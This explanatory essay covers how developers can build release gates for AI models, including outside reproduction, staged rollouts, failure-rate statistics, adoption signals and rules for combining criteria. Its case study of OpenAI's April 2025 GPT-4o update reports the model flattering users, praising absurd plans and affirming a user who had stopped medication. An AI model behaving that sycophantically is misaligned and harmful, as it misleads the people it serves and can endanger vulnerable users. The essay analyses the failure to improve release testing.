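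The contract should allow the outsiders to publish any result without the developer's approval. The developer may reasonably ask for a short period to correct factual errors and remove security details. In the invented gate this lasts ten working days, after which the outsiders publish even if the developer disagrees. Their report should contain enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, also lists this as a purpose of evaluators' disclosures.

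A reproduction by definition uses the developer's tests, which is a limitation because the developer will have chosen tests on which its model does well. OpenAI describes its independent laboratory testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. A gate can combine reproduction with open-ended testing. The invented developer reserves a fifth of the outsiders' paid time for tests they choose, and the team publishes those results next to the rerun.

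Choosing a team would be easier if somebody licensed them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI tool meets stated requirements. Each finding would apply to one defined service, not to a developer or brand, and checks would continue after deployment because systems change. Not every tool would need checking. A model might need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails.

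### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Companies often withhold the materials that outsiders need to reproduce a result. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what is typically missing for each type of safety claim. A claim like "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" usually comes without the prompts, the instructions given to raters, or the reason for the threshold. When a red team concludes that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons, the protocol and the reason for the threshold are usually missing. Anthropic was fairly open when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

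The companies sometimes have a good reason not to publish their tests. A test of weapons knowledge can spread that knowledge, and a list of prompts that defeat a safety filter can be used to defeat it. Publishing either would harm people to satisfy readers, most of whom would never rerun the test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review for such material. The developer shows it to a panel or approved auditors and publishes a summary with reasons for each redaction. Everything else needed to rerun the test is public by default, and evidence that even the panel can't see doesn't count towards a release. Reviewers can challenge a request for secrecy, since a company might call an embarrassing test dangerous. The precedent is ACM's badges, which let authors show proprietary materials to reviewers without publishing them.

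This answers the objection about danger fairly well, but the panel would be hard to staff, because there can't be many people who understand weapons tests, can keep secrets and don't depend on the company for work. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their rules for papers at one academic conference, NeurIPS, so a company can avoid them by publishing its claims on its own website, as most do. A release gate can apply the same rules wherever the claim appears. The invented developer can publish nearly everything about its 400 tasks once it has retired them, and would reserve confidential review for the attack code that the second outside team produces.

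Evals-Consensus is an initiative to agree on common standards for good evaluation practice. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see how the group answered and then answer again. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026), the process works much like a pre-registered protocol and draws on people from government, industry, universities and evaluation practice. In June 2026 the initiative published its first guidance, which covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, with a statement signed by individuals and organisations worldwide (AI Evaluation Digest, *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, 2026).

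A Delphi process identifies what its participants can agree on, which isn't necessarily what works. Documentation is probably easier to agree on because it takes developers little effort. Requiring outsiders to verify a product's readiness before launch would take developers more time and give them less control over the launch date, so for now a developer that wants this check will have to add it to its own release gate.

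## Collecting evidence from real use

After the outside rerun, the developer of the invented coding model has two scores on the same 400 tasks. Neither score measures how the model behaves when programmers give it their own code and act on its answers.

People have to use an artifact before anyone can show that its use went well, so a gate that requires evidence from real use can seem circular. Releasing in stages avoids this problem if each gate requires only evidence that the previous stage could have produced. For example, the results of four weeks of use by sixty engineers determine whether fifteen companies get access, and the companies' experience determines whether 5,000 strangers do.

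The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, has long based a specification's status partly on evidence of real use. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of its rules, usually lets a specification become a "Proposed Standard" before anyone has implemented it. The specification then stays at that level for at least six months and moves up only after widespread and successful use.

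The earliest users still take a risk because they have little evidence to rely on. The developer should therefore start with people who can recognise a fault and whose access it can withdraw.

### Shadow running, canaries, A/B tests and pilots

Developers have four common ways to expose an artifact to real work a little at a time.

| Method | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
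| Shadow running | The new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers | Crashes, slowness, cost, answers that differ from the old version's | How users react, and anything that depends on what they do next |
| Canary rollout | The developer sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and widens it if the error figures stay normal | Faults that the logs record and that happen fairly often | Rare faults, slow harm, and faults that nobody is counting |
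| A/B test | The developer assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the groups | Average differences in ratings and habits, even small ones | Faults that users enjoy, and harm to a few people that the average hides |
| Partner pilot | A few chosen organisations use the artifact in their own work and report back | Poor fit with real workplaces, and mistakes that only an expert would notice | Rare faults, misuse, and the habits of users the developer would not have chosen |

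Shadow running is the safest way to collect this evidence because nobody relies on the new version's answers. But a user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so the developer can judge the new version only one reply at a time. If the system is an agent, the developer must also stop the shadow version from acting, or customers could receive duplicate emails.

A canary rollout limits how many real users a new version puts at risk. Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. If that version deletes a user's files once in 100,000 sessions, the canary will produce one such failure a day on average. The chance that it produces none is 37% on any given day and still 5% over three days. Before the rollout starts, the developer should therefore set its length and the figures that would stop it. The developer also has to make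 sure that the logs can register the failure, because software can detect a crash automatically but not bad advice.

In an A/B test, users are assigned to versions at random, so a difference between the groups comes either from the version or from chance. With enough participants, the test can detect small changes. If users give a thumbs-down in 2% of sessions with the old model, the developer needs about 13,800 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. However, the developer learns only about what it measures.

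Partner pilots involve too few people for that kind of statistics, but the participants can explain what went wrong. A senior engineer can tell the developer that the model's code passes every test but will be impossible to maintain. But partners who get early access or a discount have a reason to give favorable feedback. The developer in our example asks all fifteen companies for a weekly list of failures in a fixed format and publishes how many companies dropped out.

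All of these methods need a service that the developer runs, so it has to finish collecting this evidence during the hosted stages.

### How much a clean record proves

Developers often report that a preview ran without a serious failure, which is more reassuring the more sessions the preview included. If the true failure rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

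If 3,000 sessions produce no serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could still be as high as 0.1%. At ten million sessions a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 sessions can't show that.

The table applies the rule to the invented model, with an invented number of sessions at each stage and no serious failures.

| Stage | Sessions without a serious failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures a day at ten million sessions |
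|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Named partners | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1,250 |
| Opt-in preview | 400,000 | 1 in 133,000 | 75 |
| General availability | 6.5 million | 1 in 2.2 million | about 5 |

Developers go through the stages in order because each supports a stronger statement than the one before. A developer can also work backwards from the highest failure rate it could tolerate. If that were one serious failure per million sessions, it would need three million sessions without a serious failure.

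Real records are usually weaker evidence than the rule implies, because it assumes that somebody notices every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, a preview with 3,000 sessions and no reports is compatible with a true rate of 1%. The rule also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 3,000 sessions came from 100 people, and the fault only appears with a certain kind of user, such as someone in a mental health crisis, the developer has in effect tested only 100 users, and up to 3% of future users could be affected. The sessions also have to resemble later use, so a clean record from fifteen chosen companies can't support any figure for misuse.

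### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update went through several of these checks before OpenAI had to withdraw it. OpenAI says its review process at the time began with automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Staff experts then talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use.

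The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test probably didn't reveal the problem because training had pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly, and the test measured those same ratings. Once a developer has trained on a measure, it is no longer an independent check.

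The expert testers were the only independent check left, and they reported just a vague unease. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

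Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported in the meantime. The model praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These reports don't show how common such conversations were, and nobody has published a count. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon response would have reached many of them.

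A slower rollout would have limited the damage, because complaints would have started while fewer people had the update. But it might not have revealed the fault any sooner, since a small group had already used the update for some time in the A/B test, and the summary figures looked good. OpenAI could have learned more from the same group by reading a sample of their conversations, or by checking how often the model agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

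OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch. The company committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase for some launches, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI follows the rule on blocking launches, since they would rarely hear about a blocked launch. According to Georgetown Law, as of July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged for anyone to verify them, or disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model.

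The new rule could let a tester's unease hold up any launch, unless the gate treats unease as a reason to run another test instead of as a veto. In the invented gate, any expert tester can file a written objection, and the developer then has ten days to write a test for the suspected fault. The decider has to answer the objection in writing before the release goes ahead. Public test sets for sycophancy already existed, so a short delay would probably have been enough to catch the problem in GPT-4o.

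A developer can reasonably hold back a model because its users dislike it, but users' approval doesn't prove that a model is good and shouldn't override a tester's doubts.

### Adoption signals, from weak to strong

Everything so far has been deployment evidence. Adoption evidence concerns whether independent people choose the artifact and keep using it, and it can conflict with deployment evidence. A model can be popular but faulty, or reliable but ignored because a cheaper one came out the same week. Adoption evidence can support a claim that an artifact is useful, but not a claim that it is safe.

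Signals of adoption are stronger when they cost the user more.

| Signal | What it costs the user | How it gets inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A request for a file | Automated tests, bots, repeated downloads |
| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | One click | Bought stars, exchanges between users, gifts |
| Paid use | Money | Discounts, free credits, bundles, customers who are also investors |
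| Independent builds | Skilled work | Trivial copies, spam, projects that the developer paid for |
| Continued use after a trial | A decision to stay | Forgotten subscriptions, high switching costs, automated jobs that nobody turned off |

Downloads and stars are both very weak evidence of use, because neither proves that anyone ran the artifact. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, mainly through download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model adds to the total every time it runs. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees may count as a single download. Automated requests inflate the counts of small models most. A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50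 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

Download counts can be cleaned, but the choice of method affects the rankings. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records on 851,000 models and counted at most one download per user per day. They found that old software keeps fetching models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM's automated tests download a small model called OPT-125M. Many of their analyses therefore exclude downloads of models more than a year old.

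By one count, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. Lambert and Brand instead put Qwen ahead, with 325.4 million total downloads by September 2025, compared with 128.2 million for DeepSeek by January 2026. The two counts cover different models and periods, so both may be right. But each company could truthfully cite the count that puts it ahead, so a gate that uses downloads has to name the source and the counting rule in advance.

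Lambert and Brand also offer a fairer way to compare models, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count in its size group b. For models with one to five billion parameters, C₁₀ was 500,000 after 30 days, so a model in this group with 300,000 downloads at that point would score only 0.6.

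The score can change a lot in three months. MiniMax M2.1 had 4.16 times the tenth-place figure after a week but 0.78 times after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.64 to 9.55. A first-week figure probably reflects publicity more than usefulness, so a gate should use a later one. RAM corrects for size and age but still includes bot activity.

Cumulative totals also hide abandonment because they can't fall. By March 2026 Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads, second only to Qwen. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models, Llama's share of the text processed by open models had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. That data includes only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" may mean that Llama had dropped off the list. Longpre and colleagues found OpenRouter's selection of models and user base too limited,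 and its figures skewed towards models that companies don't offer elsewhere. A free promotion or a model that writes long answers can also raise the volume of text.

GitHub stars are easy to fake. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time. They found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with campaigns to collect them. Sellers typically offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Most of the suspected fake stars promoted short-lived malware, and AI projects were among the most common recipients of the rest.

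Fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. A few fake stars don't prove that a project's owner bought them, since the accounts that give them also star popular projects to look normal. Even genuine stars correlate only moderately with use, so a release gate can ignore stars entirely.

Paid use is better evidence than free use because the customer gives something up. The developer should count only customers that pay the normal price, and exclude any that it has invested in or that have invested in it.

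An independent build takes more commitment because someone has to spend time making the artifact work for their own purpose. For open models, the closest public measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that other people have adapted from the original. Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies and derivatives with five downloads or fewer, but spam still distorted their figures for June 2024.

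Continued use is the strongest signal if the users were free to leave. In the invented gate, fifteen partner companies use the hosted model free of charge, then must decide whether to pay the ordinary price. The gate requires at least ten of them to still be using it eight weeks later. With so few companies the result is imprecise, because ten out of fifteen is compatible with anything from about 38% to 88% of similar companies staying. If the model passes, the developer can claim that it was useful to most of the partners, but can't predict its market share.

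Download counts can't inform the decision to release the weights publicly, because they begin only after the release, which can't be undone. The developer can use them for later decisions, such as how long to keep fixing faults in the model.

### Two independent implementations

The IETF requires evidence of widespread use before a specification can become a full Internet Standard. Previously, a specification first needed a report that two implementations from different code bases worked together, and then, at a later level, widespread use. Very few specifications reached that later level. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011), better known as RFC 6410, merged the two conditions, so that widespread use of several implementations now serves as the evidence that they work together.

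Salz and Bradner's draft, which would replace RFC 6410, lists the current criteria. A specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience. It must have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much more complicated. If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two parties must have obtained one separately. The draft had reached the working group's final call for comments in July 2026, according to IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*.

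Requiring two implementations exposes gaps in the specification. If the people who wrote the specification also wrote the only program that follows it, the program may work because of things they know but never wrote down. A second team that has only the document will get stuck at those gaps.

The rule applies almost directly to a benchmark or a tool. Two organisations could each write a harness from the benchmark's documentation, run the same model and compare their scores. The rule fits models less well, because nobody can independently produce the same weights. The nearest equivalent is two products that unconnected teams have built on the model without the developer's help and that customers rely on.

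An earlier IETF document, RFC 5657, *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard* (Dusseault and Sparks, 2009), explains what the evidence should look like. It quotes the full text of a real report that was not good enough: "A partial list of implementations include: Cray SGI Netstar IBM HP Network Systems Convex". The list omits how anyone knew that the products worked together, whether from a laboratory test or from actual use, and whether anybody had asked the companies about features that caused trouble. Many AI products launch with a row of customers' logos, which is the same kind of evidence.

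A good report can be short. Dusseault and Sparks praise one about an email feature. It lists seven implementations and states that these and others had been in wide use for some time with no reported interoperability problems. Because the implementations came from different companies, a reader can infer that most of the code was written independently. Some other reports described the test method at length but hardly mentioned what had worked and what had failed.

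Under their strict definition of independence, different people at different organisations should write the implementations, using different code and libraries. By this standard, three products that all call the invented model through the developer's own software kit would count as one implementation. Once a protocol is in use, they consider a survey of the people who run it more useful than laboratory results. The invented developer does something similar by asking its partners which features they avoid.

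The IETF's rule has had limited influence, however. In his column *Running Code*, Huston (2021), a long-time observer of the IETF, counted 4,832 documents on the standards track in August 2021. Only 122 of them (2.5%) belonged to full Internet Standards, while 79% were still at the first level, Proposed Standard. He thinks so few documents advance because many participants see no practical difference between the two levels. He also criticised RFC 6410 for dropping the formal report on whether implementations work together. *Process Document Anachronisms* (IETF, 2026) discusses merging the two levels and notes that the Internet runs on Proposed Standards anyway.

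People who build on a Proposed Standard have no reason to wait for the next level, so the demanding gate comes too late to affect their decision to use it. The same would happen if an AI developer required evidence of real use only before removing the "preview" label from a public model.

### A small project with a deadline

Some developers have made outside use the main test in their release gate. ClisTa is a small software project that records how people and AI systems reached a decision, including the evidence, the objections and who approved it. ClisTa's *The accountability layer* gives the example of a team approving a trial of an AI support assistant. Its makers claimed that their format for debating such decisions was worth turning into a product, and *The gate* sets out the conditions under which they would drop that claim.

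At least five runs by outside teams had to be judged blind by 7 September 2026. The project could not write the teams' prompts, referee their debates or grade the results. A run counted whatever its score, and the makers asked for failed and abandoned runs too. If too few runs arrived, or the judges found no advantage, the claim would fail "on the public record". Under the terms, passing would not prove the format ready for production.

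These conditions are better than most because they name a date, a number and a consequence, and the consequence applies to the claim itself. ClisTa's *Middle rungs* adds easier ways to try the format, from a 30-second replay of an example to a 30–40 minute debate about a minor decision. Reports on minor decisions carry a separate label so they don't count towards the five.

Five runs are very few, though. If the format made no difference and each judgement were a coin toss, all five would favour it about 3% of the time, and at least four would do so about 19% of the time, so only a result of five out of five would be convincing. The project's maintainer also receives the runs, removes identifying details and picks the judges, so the judging isn't fully independent of the project. Teams that volunteer to use a demanding procedure on a hard-to-reverse decision of their own probably already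 like the idea.

In June 2026 the project's public ledger, ClisTa's *External runs*, showed no runs received, in judging or complete. The makers do not appear to have published an outcome since the deadline passed. If the count stayed at zero, their own terms require them to withdraw their claim that the format is worth turning into a product. An empty ledger would be weak evidence that the format is bad, since perhaps hardly anyone had heard of it or the full run took too much effort. Withdrawal would still be right, because the makers can't support their claim without users.

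## Combining the criteria into one decision

Before deciding whether to offer the invented coding model for download, its developer collects a benchmark score, the result of an outside rerun and a record of real use. These can conflict, since a model may pass its benchmark easily and then lose most of its trial customers. The developer therefore needs a rule that combines all the results into one decision, and must write it before seeing any of them.

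### Three rules

| Rule | What happens when a strong artifact misses one criterion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion must pass | The developer holds it back | Good artifacts often fail by bad luck |
| Weighted score | Strong results can make up for the weak one | A serious fault can disappear into the average |
| Blocking criteria, plus others that only trigger review | It depends on which criterion the artifact missed | The outcome depends on how carefully people review |

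A weighted score gives the developer a single number to test and means deciding in advance how much of one quality to trade for another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how the music service Spotify decides whether to ship a product change. The paper notes that designing a good combined measure usually takes long research and broad agreement inside a company, and that people can struggle to interpret the result.

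The averaging is a bigger problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that a combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and deaths can improve even when a drug increases deaths. The FDA therefore always wants to see the results for each component as well.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, tries to limit how far high scores can offset a low one. His index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour, its instructions and context, its legal compliance and the company's control over it, then takes the geometric mean, which a low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. An agent that scores 95, 95, 95 and 20 has an average of 76 but a geometric mean of 64, which would still pass if the pass mark were 60. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, such as a critical safety failure, which cap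 the total below the release threshold. This makes the index a version of the mixed rule. He works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the index.

Zeloni and colleagues' gate for the consulting firm is a fuller example of a mixed rule. Each check runs in one of three modes (observe, review or block), but some failures, such as leaked personal data, block a release even if someone has set the check to "observe" by mistake.

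Review helps only if the reviewers reject some versions. In simulations with 200 test cases, the software blocked 36.2% of new versions that were five points worse than the old ones, sent 41.6% to consultants and promoted the rest. If the consultants approved everything, 63.8% of the worse versions would reach customers, compared with 29.3% under the naive gate. The developer also pays for review when nothing is wrong, because the same settings held up 23.8% of versions that were no worse than before.

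A criterion should block a release if failing it would make the developer's claim false or risk irreversible harm. Review is better for results that a reasonable person might accept after investigating, such as a rise in complaints after a price increase.

### Why each criterion can keep its 5%

Running several tests usually raises the chance of a false success. If passing any one of three independent tests were enough, and each had a 5% chance of passing a bad model, a model that should fail all three would pass the gate about 14% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by making each test stricter.

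A gate that requires every test to pass needs no such correction. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, uses the example of upholstery fabric, which must meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

Suppose the fabric is unacceptable. Then it misses at least one standard, for example fire resistance. To be accepted it has to pass every test, including the one for fire resistance, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. The other tests can only reduce the chance further. If i is any standard that the fabric misses, then

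P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes test i) ≤ 0.05.

The argument works for any number of tests, even if they aren't independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because an acceptable product meets every standard (the intersection) and an unacceptable one misses at least one (the union).

Berger shows that the chance of a wrong pass is closest to 5% when a product just misses one standard and does extremely well on the others. The chance is much lower when a product misses several standards. According to *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a product that misses two independent standards passes both 5% tests 0.25% of the time.

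Some statisticians would use that slack to loosen each test so that fewer good candidates fail, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) allows this. The FDA rejects it for drug trials, and the arithmetic supports rejecting it for release gates too. With three independent tests, a developer could run each at a 37% significance level and wrongly pass 5% of the models that miss all three standards. But a model that missed one standard and excelled at the other two would pass 37% of the time.

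The limit also depends on the weakest test. The invented gate requires at least ten of fifteen partner companies to keep the model. If only half of all similar companies would keep it, ten or more of the fifteen would still do so about 15% of the time. At the 5% level, the criterion therefore supports only the weaker claim that more than about 42% of such companies would keep the model. The developer has to publish that weaker claim or recruit more partners.

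### What the strict rule costs

Suppose the model deserves to pass. It would solve just over 85% of similar tasks, and 73% of similar companies would keep it. It has about an 83% chance of reaching the benchmark threshold of 334 tasks, a 90% chance that an outside rerun lands within ten tasks of its score, and an 80% chance of keeping ten partners. If the three results are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

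0.83 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.60.

If the results are independent, the gate would stop this good model four times in ten. Dependence between them could put its chance of passing anywhere from 0.53, if the failures never coincide, to 0.80, if they overlap completely.

The chance of stopping a good artifact rises quickly as a gate adds criteria. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it has less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. They recommend dividing the acceptable risk of stopping a good artifact among the criteria. To have an 80% chance of passing three criteria, a good artifact needs about a 93% chance of passing each one. For a model at 85%, the benchmark would need about 570 tasks to give a 93% chance of passing, compared with 368 for an 80% chance.

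A remedy that takes fewer resources is to use fewer criteria that can fail by chance. The FDA advises drug companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two main measures. Checks such as comparing file hashes don't raise the risk of rejecting a good artifact, because a good artifact always passes them.

Spotify combines different kinds of evidence by shipping a change only if at least one measure it hoped to improve has clearly improved, every protected measure is demonstrably not worse by more than an agreed margin, no measure has clearly got worse, and the experiment ran properly. A tiny experiment could satisfy "not clearly worse" because it would detect hardly anything, whereas "demonstrably no worse" requires data. A gate should therefore require "demonstrably no worse" for anything that matters.

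### Retries

A developer whose good model fails the test four times in ten will be tempted to run it again. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, describes what the drug industry calls "testing into compliance", in which manufacturers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample fell within the limits, then accepted the whole batch on that result.

A model with a true success rate of 80% has a 4.3% chance of solving at least 334 of the 400 tasks. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 20%, and with ten it rises to 36%. Repeated runs on the same tasks give correlated results, so the real increase would be smaller. Repeating only the failed criterion is no safer, because only that criterion was blocking the bad model.

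A failed result should first lead to an investigation. The FDA has separate guidance for drug makers in this situation, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). In the invented gate, the developer may repeat a run only if something outside the model broke, such as a server, and the plan had already listed that kind of fault. The developer must also check the passing runs for the same fault. If the developer changes the model to fix a weakness, the changed model is a new artifact and needs new tasks.

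### What three published gates found

Amazon plans to offer advertisers an agent that answers questions about their campaigns by writing and running code. *CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's release gate, which follows the mixed rule. Code that fails to run and wrong answers block the release. Other problems, such as forgetting a condition the user set earlier, searching repeatedly for the right data, or giving different answers to the same question, lead to further review or training. The team separates these because code can run without error and still answer the wrong question.

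The agent's weighted score was 9.6 points higher than that of a system that reads the full database documentation in every prompt. The agent also scored 7.8 points higher on keeping track of users' conditions and needed a fifth as many searches. But Kolekar and colleagues publish no thresholds, count of blocking failures or verdict, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent passed. Their intermediate results show the danger of relying on one score. After the first round of training, the weighted score had risen 2.6 points, but consistency between runs, which the score leaves out, had fallen 1.4 points.

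Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, publishes his thresholds and the verdicts. He tested AI tools on six kinds of document work in finance, using four models and three set-ups, which makes 72 configurations. Each had to meet four criteria:

- at least 99% of the individual answers are correct;
- repeated runs on the same input give identical output;
- at least 95% of the passages the tool cites really appear in the source;
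- the tool's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 means no better than chance.

Of the 72 configurations, 57 got everything right in a single demonstration, and 32 met the full set of criteria. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration and then failed, 22 missed the accuracy criterion, and the other three failed only the repeatability criterion because their output changed between runs. Dropping the criteria for citations and confidence would not have changed any of these 25 verdicts.

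The 32 passes are weaker evidence than they look. All of them came from tasks that used documents Ahuja generated, and none from the two kinds of work that used real company filings. The average configuration had about 71 scored answers, so one mistake would put it below a 99% threshold. Even a perfect record on 71 answers is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Ahuja says the thresholds are one practitioner's view. He also found and corrected a mistake in one answer key, which had marked two models' correct answers as wrong.

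His basic set-up states no confidence, so the confidence criterion didn't apply to it, but a human would have to check all of its output for the same reason. A gate that skips criteria when they "don't apply" can therefore favour a tool that provides less information to check.

Kong and Cao (2026), in *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards*, apply the strictest rule of the three. Their system, CORA, uses a model to rate how much a web page repeats itself and to cite the evidence on the page. It publishes the ratings only if the model passes every check. For example, at least 95% of the model's answers must follow the required format, and at least 90% of its citations must point to something on the page. CORA never retries a failed output and counts an unreadable answer as wrong.

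Neither of the two small models the researchers tested passed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B used the right format 62.7% of the time, and none of its 358 citations was valid. SmolVLM2 never produced the format at all. But when the researchers repeated 42 runs of each model without randomness, both gave the same output every time. A gate that tested only for repeatability would therefore have passed both models, though neither was usable.

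Kong and Cao also tested their gate, which few developers seem to do. They gave it made-up sets of answers, and it released all 16 good sets and none of the 16 deliberately faulty ones. After an audit exposed a gap, they made eight more faulty sets with too many citations, too few or none, and the gate released all eight. Once they added a rule on the number of citations, it blocked those eight and still released the good sets. No real model has passed the gate, so nobody knows whether it would release a good one.

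The hypothetical developer can run a similar test with little effort by putting an old, weak model and a file with the wrong hash through the gate before the real run. If either passes, the gate needs fixing.

### Who decides and who can grant a waiver

Programs can decide clear cases and leave the rest to people. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tasks goes live, one that passes fewer than 80% does not, and an authorised person must approve anything in between. The infrastructure enforces the block, so the application's own code can't bypass it. *AgentAssay* (2026) also sends inconclusive results to a person, on the grounds that teams may be willing to accept them with human oversight. That is reasonable for a hosted tool, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights should treat an inconclusive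 result as a failure.

Human approval is useful only if it can change what happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns about approval steps that record a click while the release goes ahead regardless. A team might require that the approver can see the hash of the exact file and cancel a queued release before it reaches the live system. The guide acknowledges that the evidence for human approval is thin. The hypothetical developer names one decider, who doesn't manage the training team and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date.

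A waiver is permission to proceed even though a criterion has failed. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must publicly report each waiver of these safeguards with a justification, and must pause or stop any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

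A developer that waives a release criterion should record the criterion, the measured result, the reason, who signed, any extra precautions and the waiver's end date. The criterion should stay marked as "not met", so that readers can see both the failure and the decision to accept it. Someone senior to the decider should sign, because the decider is under the most pressure on launch day. If the developer keeps waiving the same criterion, it should change that criterion before the next release.

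No one should be able to waive a blocking criterion for a step that can't be undone, because a waiver removes that criterion's 5% limit.

### When a pass expires

A pass applies to one version of an artifact, tested in one way for one kind of use. Zeloni and colleagues cancel their validation whenever the model that scores the answers changes, because companies update hosted models without notice. They also store hashed copies of the test data and settings so an auditor can later reconstruct the decision.

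The invented developer lists in advance which changes reopen the gate.

| Change | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|
| New weights, even after a short retraining | The whole gate |
| New system prompt or safety filter | Safety tests and a canary rollout |
| New harness or scoring program | The benchmark run, for both the new and the previous model |
| New kind of customer or task | The evidence from real use |
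| Leaked or faulty benchmark tasks | The benchmark criterion, on new tasks |

Repeating all the checks after each small change would be a mistake, because a good model would have a 40% chance of failing each time. A pass also expires after six months, even if nothing has changed. By then newer models may have made the comparison with the previous model irrelevant, and the tasks may have leaked.

The gate for a hosted model should also include a rollback plan. The developer keeps the previous version ready to run, rehearses the switch, and names someone on duty who can order it without calling a meeting. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and a smaller company that had never practised could easily need longer. The plan also needs backups and a way to contact affected users, in case an agent has deleted files or sent emails.

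For public weights, the most the plan can include is taking down the file and publishing a warning that gives its hash.

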